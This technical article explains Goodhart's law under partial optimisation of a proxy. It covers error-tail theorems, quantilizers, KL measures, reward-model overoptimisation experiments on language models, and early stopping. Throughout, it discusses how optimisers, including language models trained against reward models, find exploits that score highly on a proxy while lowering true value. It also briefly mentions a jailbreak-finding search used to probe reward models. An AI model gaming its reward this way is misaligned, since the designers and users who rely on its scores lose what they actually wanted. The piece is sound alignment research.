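# Goodhart failures under approximate optimisation of a proxy objective

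## Proxies, true objectives and ways of optimising less than fully

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide to what people care about once someone starts to optimise it. The British economist Charles Goodhart stated it in a 1975 article on monetary policy, warning that a pattern found in past data tends "to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone trying to use it for control. The best-known wording came later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

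The damage the effect does depends on how hard the optimiser pushes. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) make this point in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* and add that artificial intelligence makes the problem more pressing by supplying more optimising power. If the damage depends on the pressure, a designer with an imperfect measure can optimise it only part of the way instead of trusting it completely or discarding it.

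### Proxy value, true value and error

An action is anything an optimiser can choose, such as a plan, a job candidate or a chatbot's answer. For any action a, let V(a) be its true value, meaning how good it is by the designer's standard, and let U(a) be its proxy value, the score that the optimiser tries to raise. The error is X(a) = U(a) − V(a), which is positive when the score is too high. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) starts from the same decomposition, writing the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy.

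The designer cannot optimise V directly, because nobody can write V down or compute it for every action. In language model training, the usual proxy is a reward model, trained on people's preference judgements to score another model's outputs. An exploit is an action with a very high proxy value and a low true value.

Optimising a proxy often raises true value for a while and then lowers it. The peak is the amount of optimisation at which true value is highest. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the word overoptimisation for optimising a proxy so much that it starts to hurt the true objective, which here means any optimisation past the peak.

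*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* describes an everyday case from England. The government asked each ambulance trust to reach 75 per cent of category A calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within 8 minutes. The target had a medical reason. In a Scottish dataset of people who had a cardiac arrest outside hospital and were reached by an ambulance within 14 minutes, 6 per cent survived to leave hospital, and researchers estimated that arrival within 8 or 5 minutes would have raised the figure to between 8 and 10 per cent. From 2002 the government published star ratings in which this target counted heavily. The number of trusts meeting it rose from three in 2000–2001 to 26 of 31 in 2004–2005.

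Part of that improvement came from altered records. Inspectors found that staff in around a third of trusts had "corrected" response times by hand, and one trust's records showed a large spike at exactly 8 minutes. The inspectors also estimated that even the largest corrections had improved a trust's figure by at most 6 per cent, against gains of up to 20 per cent since 1999. So the pressure raised both the true value and the error, and most of the measured gain seems to have been real. But that estimate covers only the altered times. Trusts also decided which calls belonged in category A, and the share they placed there varied fivefold, so the total error may have been much larger.

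### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart effects into four kinds. In *regressional* Goodhart, selecting for a high score also selects for noise. An option with a very high score probably has both a high true value and a high error, so its true value tends to be lower than its score. *Extremal* Goodhart occurs when very high scores arise only in conditions unlike those in which anyone checked the proxy, as when the wind exceeds the design tolerance of the instrument that measures it. In *causal* Goodhart, someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that form part of the world they act on, gives the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain. In *adversarial* Goodhart, a second agent with its own goals knows which measure is in use and makes the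 wrong things score well. The standard example, which may not be true, is that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

Demski and Garrabrant claim that the four types of failure tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation, in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. Their reasoning is clearest for the last two. Weak optimisation selects typical actions, where an extremal failure may not show up, and a search has to be powerful to find candidates that themselves behave strategically. They offer the order as a rough generalisation and do not measure it. The ambulance case fits it poorly, since a clerk needs hardly any optimising power to retype a response time. The claim is more plausible when the only pressure on the proxy comes from the optimiser's own search, and not from people whose careers depend on the proxy.

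*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version of these categories, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be useful and that the regressional kind does not resemble anything Goodhart's original law was about. The second objection matters for partial optimisation. Regressional error makes a high score an overestimate, but the overestimated option can still be the best one available, in which case optimising less only loses value. With an exploit, by contrast, more optimisation leads to a worse result.

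### What "approximately maximised" can mean

People use the phrase for several procedures that have little in common beyond falling short of the maximum.

A designer can stop training early, before the proxy value levels off. Training changes a system step by step, so whether this helps depends on which versions of the system it produces and in what order. If exploits appear near the start, stopping early comes too late to avoid them.

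A designer can limit optimisation by searching only a sample of the options. The standard version, best-of-n, draws n candidates from a reference distribution and keeps the one with the highest proxy value. The reference distribution is the distribution of actions or outputs before any optimisation, such as the things people ordinarily do or the answers an untuned model gives. A reference distribution that describes how an agent behaves is usually called a reference policy.

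A designer can have the optimiser maximise the proxy value minus a penalty that grows as its behaviour departs from the reference policy. The optimiser may maximise this combined score as hard as it can, so only the penalty restrains it.

A designer can randomise among actions that score well on the proxy. For example, a quantilizer ranks the actions in a reference distribution by proxy value and picks at random from the top fraction q.

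A designer can set a threshold for the proxy instead of maximising it. A satisficer takes any action whose proxy value reaches that threshold, but this rule does not specify which of the acceptable actions it will take.

A search can also fail to find the proxy's optimum, because the algorithm runs out of time or stops at a solution that is better than nearby ones but worse than a distant one. Nobody chooses the size of this shortfall, and a faster computer or a better algorithm may remove it without anyone intending that.

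Mild optimisation is the general name for designs meant to pursue an objective without optimising it as far as possible. The wiki entry *Mild optimization* gives the example of an AI system whose task is to paint one car pink. A mild optimiser paints the car and stops, without trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score. The entry distinguishes mild optimisation from low impact. A system that minimises its side effects can still do so as hard as possible, and it may then find a flaw in the definition of "side effect", just as it might have found one in the original goal.

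Optimising less than fully, in the sense used here, is different from coming numerically close to the maximum. In computer science, an approximation algorithm might guarantee 99 per cent of the best possible score, but that guarantee applies only to the proxy U. If every action that scores this highly is an exploit, the algorithm gives up to 1 per cent of the proxy value and still chooses an exploit.

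### Measuring the amount of optimisation

The natural measure of how much a procedure optimises is n for best-of-n, q for a quantilizer, and the number of steps for training. These measures are not directly comparable, so if one team drew 100 samples and another trained for 100 steps, we cannot tell from these numbers alone which team optimised more.

*Measuring Optimization Power* proposes bits as a common unit of optimisation. If a random choice has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of doing at least as well as the outcome achieved, that outcome represents n bits. For example, an outcome that only one random choice in 1,024 would match or beat represents 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. Applied to the proxy, this measures how high the outcome ranks by U.

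A more widely used measure compares whole distributions. Write π₀(a) for the probability of action a under the reference distribution and π(a) for its probability after optimisation. The probability ratio π(a)/π₀(a) gives the number of times likelier the action has become. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average of the logarithm of that ratio, with each action weighted by its probability after optimisation:

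$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Suppose that a model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that optimisation changes these to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Answer A contributes 0.2 × ln 0.4 = −0.183, answer B contributes nothing because its probability did not change, and answer C contributes 0.5 × ln 2.5 = 0.458. The total is about 0.275 nats. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

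For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, a formula that *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses to state the degree of optimisation. A random choice from the top fraction q makes each action in that fraction 1/q times as likely, so the divergence is ln(1/q). The table compares the two methods on this measure, assuming a large set of actions with no ties in proxy value.

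| Largest probability ratio | Random choice from the top fraction | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | q = 10%: 2.30 nats | n = 10: 1.40 nats |
| 100 | q = 1%: 4.61 nats | n = 100: 3.62 nats |
| 1,000 | q = 0.1%: 6.91 nats | n = 1,000: 5.91 nats |

The largest probability ratio and the KL divergence measure different things, and the difference matters most for rare actions. If an action's probability rises from one in a million under the reference policy to one in a thousand, and all other probabilities are scaled down evenly, the action becomes 1,000 times likelier. Yet the divergence is only about 0.006 nats, because it is an average and gives little weight to an action that is still rare. If that action is catastrophic, a small KL divergence offers little reassurance. A limit on the probability ratio would rule out this change if it were set below 1,000.

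KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing different optimisation methods, although it gives clean trends within one method. Gao and colleagues reached this conclusion after optimising language models against reward models, both by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model repeatedly towards higher-scoring outputs. A large reward model stood in for the true objective. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the true score and to lower it. Without a penalty, its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas the divergence for best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n. Gao and colleagues also point out that some changes to a model raise the divergence without affecting the proxy score or the true score, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal.

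When they plotted the true score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, but reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the scores and reached a higher peak. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise puts the KL distance of reinforcement learning well above that of best-of-n. It adds that researchers monitor this distance during training partly because a very large value can mean a bug.

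### When full maximisation is safe

There is one simple case in which none of this restraint is necessary. Suppose the error is at most ε in size for every available action, so that U(a) and V(a) never differ by more than ε. Let â be the action with the highest proxy value and a* the action with the highest true value. Then

$$V(\hat a) \;\ge\; U(\hat a) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; U(a^*) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; V(a^*) - 2\varepsilon$$

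The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because no action has a higher proxy value than â. A full maximiser of the proxy therefore loses at most 2ε of true value compared with the best action. The loss can come very close to 2ε. For example, with ε = 1, the best plan might have a true value of 10 and a proxy value of 9. The maximiser would instead choose a plan with a true value of 8.02 and a proxy value of 9.01, losing 1.98 of true value.

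The proof uses the standard fact that the maximum of one function exceeds the maximum of another by no more than the largest gap between them at any single point. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) uses the same inequality to bound the difference between an optimal value and the optimal value under a proxy. Applied to V and U, the inequality accounts for one ε, since the best true value can exceed the best proxy value by at most ε. The other ε comes from the error on the action the maximiser takes.

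Optimising less than fully weakens this guarantee. If the optimiser stops at a proxy value up to δ below the maximum, the loss can be as large as 2ε + δ, by the same argument. When the proxy is always within ε of the true objective, a designer who wants the best worst-case guarantee should therefore maximise the proxy.

This protection depends on the error being small for every available action. A small average error is not enough, because a maximiser chooses the action with the highest U, and a large positive error can make U high. Partial optimisation is therefore worth considering only if errors are larger among the actions that optimisation reaches than among ordinary ones.

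*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) gives one good reason to expect this. It studies a proxy that covers only some of the attributes people care about. If the proxy is continuous and always rises with the attributes it includes, and if the optimisation converges, then every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. This happens because the optimiser moves resources from the omitted attributes to those that raise the proxy, and eventually the proxy and true value diverge.

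How quickly large errors become rare also matters. Error is light-tailed if large errors become rare at least exponentially fast as their size increases, as with a bell curve. It is heavy-tailed if they become rare more slowly, so that very large errors occur far more often than a bell curve would suggest.

### Ten thousand plans

In an artificial example, an agent can choose among 10,000 plans. For 9,990 of them, the proxy value equals the true value, and these values are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The other ten plans are exploits, each with a proxy value of 100 and a true value of −100. The reference distribution assigns every plan the same probability.

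This is what Manheim and Garrabrant call a change in regime, a kind of extremal Goodhart in which the relation between measure and goal shifts once the measure passes some level. Here, V = U up to a proxy value of 10, and V = U − 200 above it.

A plan drawn at random has an expected true value of

(9,990 × 5 + 10 × (−100)) / 10,000 = 4.895,

or about 4.9. Its expected proxy value is about 5.1, so over random plans the proxy overstates the true value by only 0.2 on average. The largest single error is 200. Put into the 2ε bound, that figure allows a loss of up to 400, which is no help when the true values themselves range only from −100 to 10.

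A full maximiser takes one of the ten exploits and gets −100. If it breaks the tie at random, each exploit is 1,000 times more likely than under the reference distribution, and the KL divergence is 6.9 nats. An agent that chose a plan at random would have done better by almost 105. Yet the proxy contains nearly all the information the designer needs, because the best ordinary plans rank immediately after the ten exploits by proxy value. Those plans are worth 10, about twice as much as a random one.

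## When further optimisation stops helping: the role of extreme errors

Full maximisation failed on the ten thousand plans because ten of them had the same enormous error. Most proxies have errors of many sizes, few of them enormous. Whether further optimisation helps or hurts then depends on how common very large errors are and which options have them.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose an analyst compares three projects that are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate is unbiased, with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. If the analyst picks the project with the highest estimate, that estimate will exceed the project's true value by 0.85 on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) studied this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It occurs because picking the highest estimate selects for noise, which Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart. The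 gap grows with the number of options, and *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts it at about twice the standard deviation of the estimates when there are 30.

Expected disappointment shrinks when the options differ in true value, though less quickly than the original paper reported. In their correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) traced the discrepancy to an error in their simulation. If each of the three projects is better than the next by one standard deviation of the noise, the expected disappointment is 0.54 rather than the reported 0.22. If the spacing is three standard deviations, it falls to 0.07.

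Selecting on the score still does better than choosing at random. With a spacing of one standard deviation, the project with the highest estimate is the best one 73 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for a random pick. Noise of this kind inflates the winning score but does not make the true value fall.

The usual remedy is to shrink each estimate towards what the analyst would have expected before seeing it. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested a version of this at Meta and report less bias than with existing methods. If every estimate is equally noisy and the errors are normal, this shrinks all the scores without changing their order, so the analyst makes the same choice but expects less from it. Shrinkage can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. For example, suppose true values follow a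 standard normal distribution. An estimate of 3 with a noise standard deviation of 1 shrinks to 1.5, while an estimate of 2 with a noise standard deviation of 0.5 shrinks only to 1.6, so the second option becomes the better choice.

### Three kinds of error

Suppose the true value V of an option drawn from the reference distribution is standard normal, so a random option is worth 0 on average, and suppose the error X is independent of V. The optimiser picks at random among the options whose proxy value U is at least t, so a higher t means more optimisation.

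Write S(x) for the probability that the error is at least x. An option with true value v passes the threshold with probability S(t − v), so

$$E[V \mid U \ge t] = \frac{E[\,V\,S(t-V)\,]}{E[\,S(t-V)\,]}$$

What matters is how strongly S(t − v) favours options with a higher v, and whether that preference grows or fades as t rises.

In the first case, the error X is standard normal and has the same distribution as the true value V. When the two add up to u, each therefore contributes half on average, so the expected true value at U = u is u/2, which keeps rising with u. Raising the threshold also favours good options more strongly. An option worth 1 is about 17 times as likely as an option worth 0 to pass a threshold of 3, and about 110 times as likely to pass a threshold of 5.

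Now let the error have an exponential tail with rate 1, so that S(x) = e⁻ˣ for positive x. An option with true value v below the threshold t then passes with probability e⁻ᵗ × eᵛ. The factor e⁻ᵗ is the same for every such option, so it cancels when we compare them. An option worth 1 is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely to pass as an option worth 0, however high the threshold. Multiplying a standard normal density by eᵛ moves its centre from 0 to 1, so the expected true value levels off at 1, and further increases in the score come only from error.

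Suppose the error follows a power law, with probability S(x) = 1/x³ of exceeding x for x ≥ 1. An option worth v is then (1 − v/t)⁻³ times as likely to pass a threshold t as an option worth 0, or about 1 + 3v/t times when t is large. An option worth 1 is 1.37 times as likely to pass as an option worth 0 at a threshold of 10, but only 1.03 times as likely at 100. Averaging v(1 + 3v/t) over a standard normal distribution gives 3/t, so the expected true value of the options that pass falls back towards 0 as the threshold rises.

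The table gives the expected true value of the selected options, calculated from the formula above.

| Threshold t | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error | Share of options passing under power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 30% |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.98 | 1.28 | 9.5% |
| 5 | 2.68 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 5.10 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.11% |
| 20 | 10.05 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.013% |

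True value peaks only in the power-law column, at a threshold slightly above 3. There, an optimiser that keeps roughly the best tenth of the options gets a true value of about 1.3, and one that keeps the best thousandth gets about 0.3. Stopping early therefore preserves true value only when the error follows a power law. With exponential error it only saves effort, and with normal error it loses true value.

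The proxy score alone doesn't show where true value peaks. Under power-law error with a threshold of 10, the selected options have an average score of about 15 but an average true value of 0.31. A designer who knew the distributions could calculate that an option scoring 3 has a higher expected true value than one scoring 10, but an optimiser that uses only the scores will choose the option scoring 10.

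### Two theorems on the tail of the error

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of the first and last cases. Its main results concern KL penalties, but Theorems 5 and 6 use the model above, in which the optimiser conditions on a high proxy value.

The cases differ in the most likely way to reach a high total U. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the blog post that began this work, points out that a normal variable which exceeds 4 standard deviations has less than a 1 per cent chance of exceeding 5. Extreme values of either part are so rare that a high U most likely combines a moderate V with a moderate X. Under the cube law, an error above 4 has a 51 per cent chance of exceeding 5, so a high U most likely comes from one huge error on an ordinary option.

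Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed error. V and X must be independent, and three further conditions must hold:

- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential. If X₁ and X₂ are two independent draws of the error, the ratio Pr(X₁ + X₂ > x) / Pr(X > x) tends to 2 as x grows. In other words, when two errors have a very large sum, the reason is almost always that one of them is very large by itself.
- The tail of V is sufficiently lighter than the tail of X. For some p > 1, the ratio tᵖ Pr(V > t) / Pr(X > t) tends to 0.

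Therefore, E[V | U ≥ t] tends to E[V] as t increases. Optimising the proxy very hard gives nearly the same average true value as not optimising at all.

The proof splits the possible true values into four ranges, using a margin h that grows with t, but much more slowly. Between −h and h, the tail of X is so flat that an option's true value barely affects its chance of passing, so the selected options have nearly the same mix of true values as before. This range contains almost all the probability and determines the average. True values below −h are rare to begin with, and even rarer among the selected options. An option with a true value between h and t − h needs both a fairly large V and a fairly large X to pass, which is an unlikely way to reach a high total when the error is subexponential. Options with true values above t − h can pass with little error, but under the third condition they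 are far rarer than errors of that size.

Theorem 6 covers errors with very light tails. Again V and X must be independent, and the ratio Pr(X > t + 1) / Pr(X > t) must tend to 0, so for large t, errors that exceed t rarely exceed t + 1. V must have a finite mean and no upper bound. Under these conditions, E[V | U > t] grows without limit as t increases.

For any level c, an option worth less than c needs an error above t − c to pass, while an option worth more than c + 1 can pass with an error of t − c − 1. As t rises, this one-unit difference becomes an overwhelming advantage, so the share of selected options worth less than c shrinks towards zero. The few that remain can't drag the average down by being unusually bad, because selection also favours the better options among them. The average value of the selected options must therefore eventually exceed c, however high c is.

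Neither theorem covers exponential error, because it is not subexponential and the ratio in Theorem 6 stays at 1/e instead of tending to 0. Error can therefore be light-tailed in the usual sense and still stop the true value from rising. The tail of the true value V matters too. If the error is heavy-tailed but V has a sufficiently heavier tail, the two exchange roles in Theorem 5, and the error returns to its ordinary average.

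### What "catastrophic" means here

Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for the outcome of Theorem 5, a return to the average of the reference distribution, although the name suggests a disaster. A reader of the original blog post objected that the designer started from this average, and that an AI company might find the result reassuring. The post's writers replied that they had in mind "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model completely loses one skill while learning another. They added that an average outcome can still be bad. If a company's alignment training achieves nothing, its model is no better aligned than the untrained one, and for a system powerful enough to put the world into a random state, the average outcome could be a catastrophe.

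In this model, the error is independent of the true value, so selecting options by a threshold on U cannot do worse on average than choosing at random, however heavy the error's tail. An option with true value v passes the threshold t with probability S(t − v), which never decreases as v increases. The threshold therefore either favours options with higher true values or treats all options alike, though a particular selected option can still be terrible. Maximising over the ten thousand plans did worse than a random choice only because the errors there were not independent of the true values.

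### Weak, strong and benign laws

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, approaches the same question through correlation. They keep the top fraction of options by proxy value and ask whether a higher proxy value still goes with a higher true value within that group. Under their weak law, the correlation falls to about zero and further optimisation is useless, while under their strong law it becomes negative and further optimisation is harmful.

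With normal error, the Goodhart effect is very weak because the correlation between proxy and true value falls towards zero extremely slowly. When the true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the correlation reaches exactly zero past a certain threshold, and the expected true value stays constant from there on. Power-law error produces the strong version of Goodhart's law, in which worse options tend to rank above better ones among the top scorers. This happens because a power-law error that exceeds a high threshold tends to exceed it by an amount proportional to that threshold. An option with a low true value needs a larger error to reach a given score, so it tends to overshoot that score by more.

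When both the true value and the error follow power laws, the outcome depends on which has the heavier tail. If the true value does, the correlation between the proxy and the true value among top scorers tends to 1. If the error has a much heavier tail, the strong law holds, but its effect may appear only under very selective search. In one example, where the error's standard deviation is 1/256 of the true value's, the true value starts to fall only when the optimiser keeps about one option in four million.

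El-Mhamdi and Hoang also derive a rule of thumb from their results. If ρ is the correlation between proxy and true value over all options, keeping a fraction of the options smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. For a correlation of 0.99 that fraction is 14 per cent, and safely keeping the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule can be far too cautious. In the power-law column of the table, the correlation is about 0.76, which gives a fraction of 87 per cent, but the true value continues to rise until the optimiser keeps only about 9 per cent.

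In their numerical work on log-normal error, the average true value, again limited to the range from 0 to 1, rises, falls, and then rises again to a higher level than before. They could not prove this and warn that the computation may be unreliable. Even if the second rise is real, the average must eventually return to its starting level. Theorem 5 guarantees this because log-normal error is subexponential and a bounded true value has no upper tail.

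Correlation is an imperfect guide to whether optimisation is working. With standard normal V and X, the correlation tends to zero among the top scorers, while the expected true value keeps growing as half the score. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this the benign case, in which the proxy becomes less and less informative within the selected group but the true value still goes to its maximum. The paper also redefines the other two laws by the true value. In its weak law, the expected true value stays below some level short of its maximum. In its strong law, the expected true value goes to its minimum. The same behaviour can therefore have different names in the two papers.

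| Error, independent of V | What happens to the expected true value | Name under the 2024 definitions | Name under the 2025 definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Rises without limit | Weak | Benign |
| Exponential | Levels off | Weak | Weak |
| Power law | Rises, then returns to the starting level | Strong | Weak |

### Measuring the tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested whether reward models have the heavy tails that would make Theorem 5 relevant. They chose Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller reward model based on Pythia 1.4B, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. Both had done reasonably well on a standard benchmark.

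In the first experiment, which used random sampling, both models scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Starling also scored 16,000 shorter texts written by Llama 7B-chat, a chatbot model. The Pythia model's scores looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify because they had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, with one outlier that could suggest a heavy tail, but another statistical test was consistent with a light one. The Llama texts are the better guide, since nobody would use random tokens as a reference distribution.

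Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring text directly. They ran 1,000 rounds of Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a method built to find strings that make a chatbot ignore its safety training. It changes a sequence piece by piece to raise the score. The sequences it found scored only a little higher than ordinary text, and Llama would almost never have written them. A model that produced the best of these sequences 1 per cent of the time would diverge from Llama by more than 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. If the error were heavy-tailed, much larger scores should be reachable with much less divergence.

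The evidence therefore favours light tails, but it covers only two models and a tiny fraction of possible inputs. There are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ token sequences of the relevant length, and a stronger search might find higher-scoring ones. Kwa and colleagues warn that heavy tails are common in other settings, such as financial returns, so future reward signals may have them even if these two models do not.

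A more serious limit is that the experiment measured the proxy value U and not the error X. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed U is strong evidence of a light-tailed X, unless X and the true value V both have heavy tails that cancel, which they do not expect in practice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang think this may well happen. Suppose a few outputs are disastrous, with a true value of −1,000, and the reward model gives them an ordinary score of 2. Their error is 1,002, yet the distribution of scores looks normal. The long upper tail of the error comes from the long lower tail of the true value. This seems the more realistic worry for a proxy that was never designed to detect disasters, and sampling more rewards could not show whether such errors exist.

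### When error depends on true value

If a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, further optimisation should not lower the true value. Yet Gao and colleagues saw it fall in their experiments on language models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of true value, because features that produce a high error may also be features that people dislike. They leave open the possibility that a better search would find heavy tails in the models they tested, or that the reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments had heavy tails.

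Critics of the original blog post had already called independence implausible. One pointed out that smiling faces are ordinarily a good sign of happy people, but counting smiles would measure nothing of value in a world with far more inanimate copies of faces than real people. The change that makes the error large in that world also changes the true value. The shift of limited resources away from omitted attributes, described earlier, can link the error and the true value in a similar way.

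Light tails offer much less protection when error depends on true value. The errors in the ten thousand plans are bounded, so their tails are as light as they can be, but a full maximiser still picks an exploit.

Majka and El-Mhamdi reach a more comforting conclusion for light tails. They let V and X be jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, and find that for large t

$$E[V \mid U > t] \approx \frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\; t$$

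With a = b = 1 and c = 0 this is t/2, as before. They require V to have a larger variance than X, which keeps the coefficient positive, and conclude that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both tails are light. But that conclusion relies heavily on joint normality. Jointly normal variables have the same linear relation at every level, so the assumption rules out the failure a designer would worry about, in which a proxy works for ordinary options but not for extreme ones.

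A counterexample from Kwa and colleagues shows how easily the result breaks. Let V be standard normal. When V is between −1 and 1, let the error be normal with a standard deviation of 2, and otherwise let it be zero. The proxy is right on average at every level of true value, and exactly right for the best options. But only mediocre options can have large positive errors, so they come to dominate the top scores. By direct calculation, the expected true value falls from about 0.74 at a threshold of 1 to about 0.32 at a threshold of 4. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, which appears to be a slip. Between −1 and 1 the error is normal and independent of V, so stronger selection slowly pushes the average up towards 1. With either limit, making the proxy more accurate for the best options has removed the unlimited gain of Theorem 6.

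Dependence between the error and the true value can also make lighter-tailed errors worse than heavier-tailed ones. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second example, the true value V has an exponential distribution with a minimum of 0, and low true values produce the largest errors. The error has a power-law tail. As optimisation increases, the expected true value falls to 0, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so a designer who knew only the shape of the tail would misjudge which error was worse.

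Optimising a proxy harder can reduce the expected true value without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but its tail is slightly heavier for worse options. Stronger selection increasingly favours these options because they are more likely to have extreme errors that inflate their proxy scores. The usual checks for bias and typical error would not distinguish them from good options.

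El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommendation system whose designer underestimates how much past recommendations change what a user wants. They draw 100,000 versions of the algorithm and score each one on the designer's measure and on the user's actual satisfaction. The two scores have a correlation of 0.8, but the version ranked highest by the designer's measure scores only 986 on actual satisfaction, compared with 56,539 for the best version. They do not offer this as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that the top scorer on a well-correlated measure can be a very poor choice, even when no exploit was planted in advance.

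*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats the reward used to train a language model as a mixture of true quality and a spurious part, and shows that the outcome of training depends on how the spurious part varies with true quality. In an example with two levels of quality, training lowers the share of acceptable answers even though the reward looked predictive before training.

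Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the peak in true value in advance, because that would require knowing the distribution of the error, which in turn requires a formal description of the true value that the designer does not have. They regard the case where further optimisation does harm as a plausible default for general-purpose AI systems, and conclude that optimisation needs a principled limit. They acknowledge that the underlying results hold only for particular families of distributions.

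They overstate one requirement when they say that the error must have a thinner tail than the true value to avoid the harmful case. Under Theorem 6, the true value can have the thinner tail, provided that the error is independent and light-tailed enough. Their point about ignorance is stronger, but ignorance is also a reason against limiting optimisation. A designer who cannot locate the peak also cannot tell whether there is one, and if there is none, a limit sacrifices true value. With the normal error in the table, stopping at a threshold of 3 as a precaution would give up about two thirds of the true value available at a threshold of 10.

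## Early stopping during training

Whether stopping training early helps depends on the path training takes, since true value may rise along one stretch and fall along the next. The best-understood use of early stopping is to prevent overfitting. Designers can usually tell when to stop in that case, but they usually can't when the reward is misspecified.

### Overfitting as a Goodhart effect

A model overfits when it learns accidental features of its training data and therefore predicts new data worse. The proxy is the training loss, a measure of the model's errors on the training data that training is designed to reduce. The true objective is accuracy on data the model has not seen. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) reports that applied mathematicians were using early stopping by 1974 and neural network researchers by 1989.

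They analyse least squares, which fits a linear formula to data by minimising the total squared error. Gradient descent starts with every coefficient at zero and repeatedly adjusts them to lower that error as fast as possible. If the steps are very small, training can be treated as running in continuous time t. The inputs can be separated into independent directions, each with a strength s that measures how much the data vary along it. By time t, gradient descent has fitted a fraction 1 − e^(−ts) of what full least squares would fit in that direction.

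Ridge regression instead limits the fit by adding a penalty of λ times the squared size of the coefficients. It fits a fraction s/(s + λ) in each direction. Setting λ = 1/t makes it behave like early stopping, as these values for t = 10 show.

| Strength of direction | Fraction fitted by gradient descent, t = 10 | Fraction fitted by ridge, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 99.995% | 90.9% |
| s = 0.01 | 9.5% | 9.1% |

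Early stopping and ridge regression both fit most of the strong direction and little of the weak one. Ali and colleagues prove that, for every t, the expected squared error of the coefficients when training stops at time t is at most 1.69 times the error under ridge with λ = 1/t. They also show that the stopped solution exactly minimises a penalised loss, so in this case stopping early on one objective gives the same result as fully optimising another. The penalty on a direction of strength s is s/(e^(ts) − 1).

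The expected squared error shows why there is a best time to stop. If b is the true coefficient in some direction, σ² the variance of the noise and n the number of data points, that direction contributes

$$b^2 e^{-2ts} + \frac{\sigma^2}{ns}\left(1-e^{-ts}\right)^2$$

The first term falls as the model learns the true coefficient, while the second rises as the model fits noise. The second term ends up larger in weak directions because it is divided by s.

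If two directions have strengths 1 and 0.01, both have b = 0.5, and σ²/n = 0.01, the total error changes with training time as follows.

| Training time t | 0 | 1 | 10 | 22 | 100 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total expected squared error | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 1.01 |

The training loss falls throughout, but the error is lowest at about t = 22. A model trained indefinitely ends with twice the error of an untrained one.

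Early stopping works here because gradient descent fits the strong directions first, and the data are most reliable in those directions. The method does not detect noise. If the people who labelled the data all made the same mistake, and it lay along a strong direction, the model would learn it early. Stopping soon afterwards would preserve the mistake and prevent the model from learning whatever remained.

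### Finding the peak with held-out data

Designers rarely know b or σ², so they cannot calculate when to stop. They hold back part of the data and test the model on it at intervals during training. Because the model has not trained on this data, its errors there estimate the true objective. When those errors start to rise, designers stop training and keep the version with the lowest error on the held-out data.

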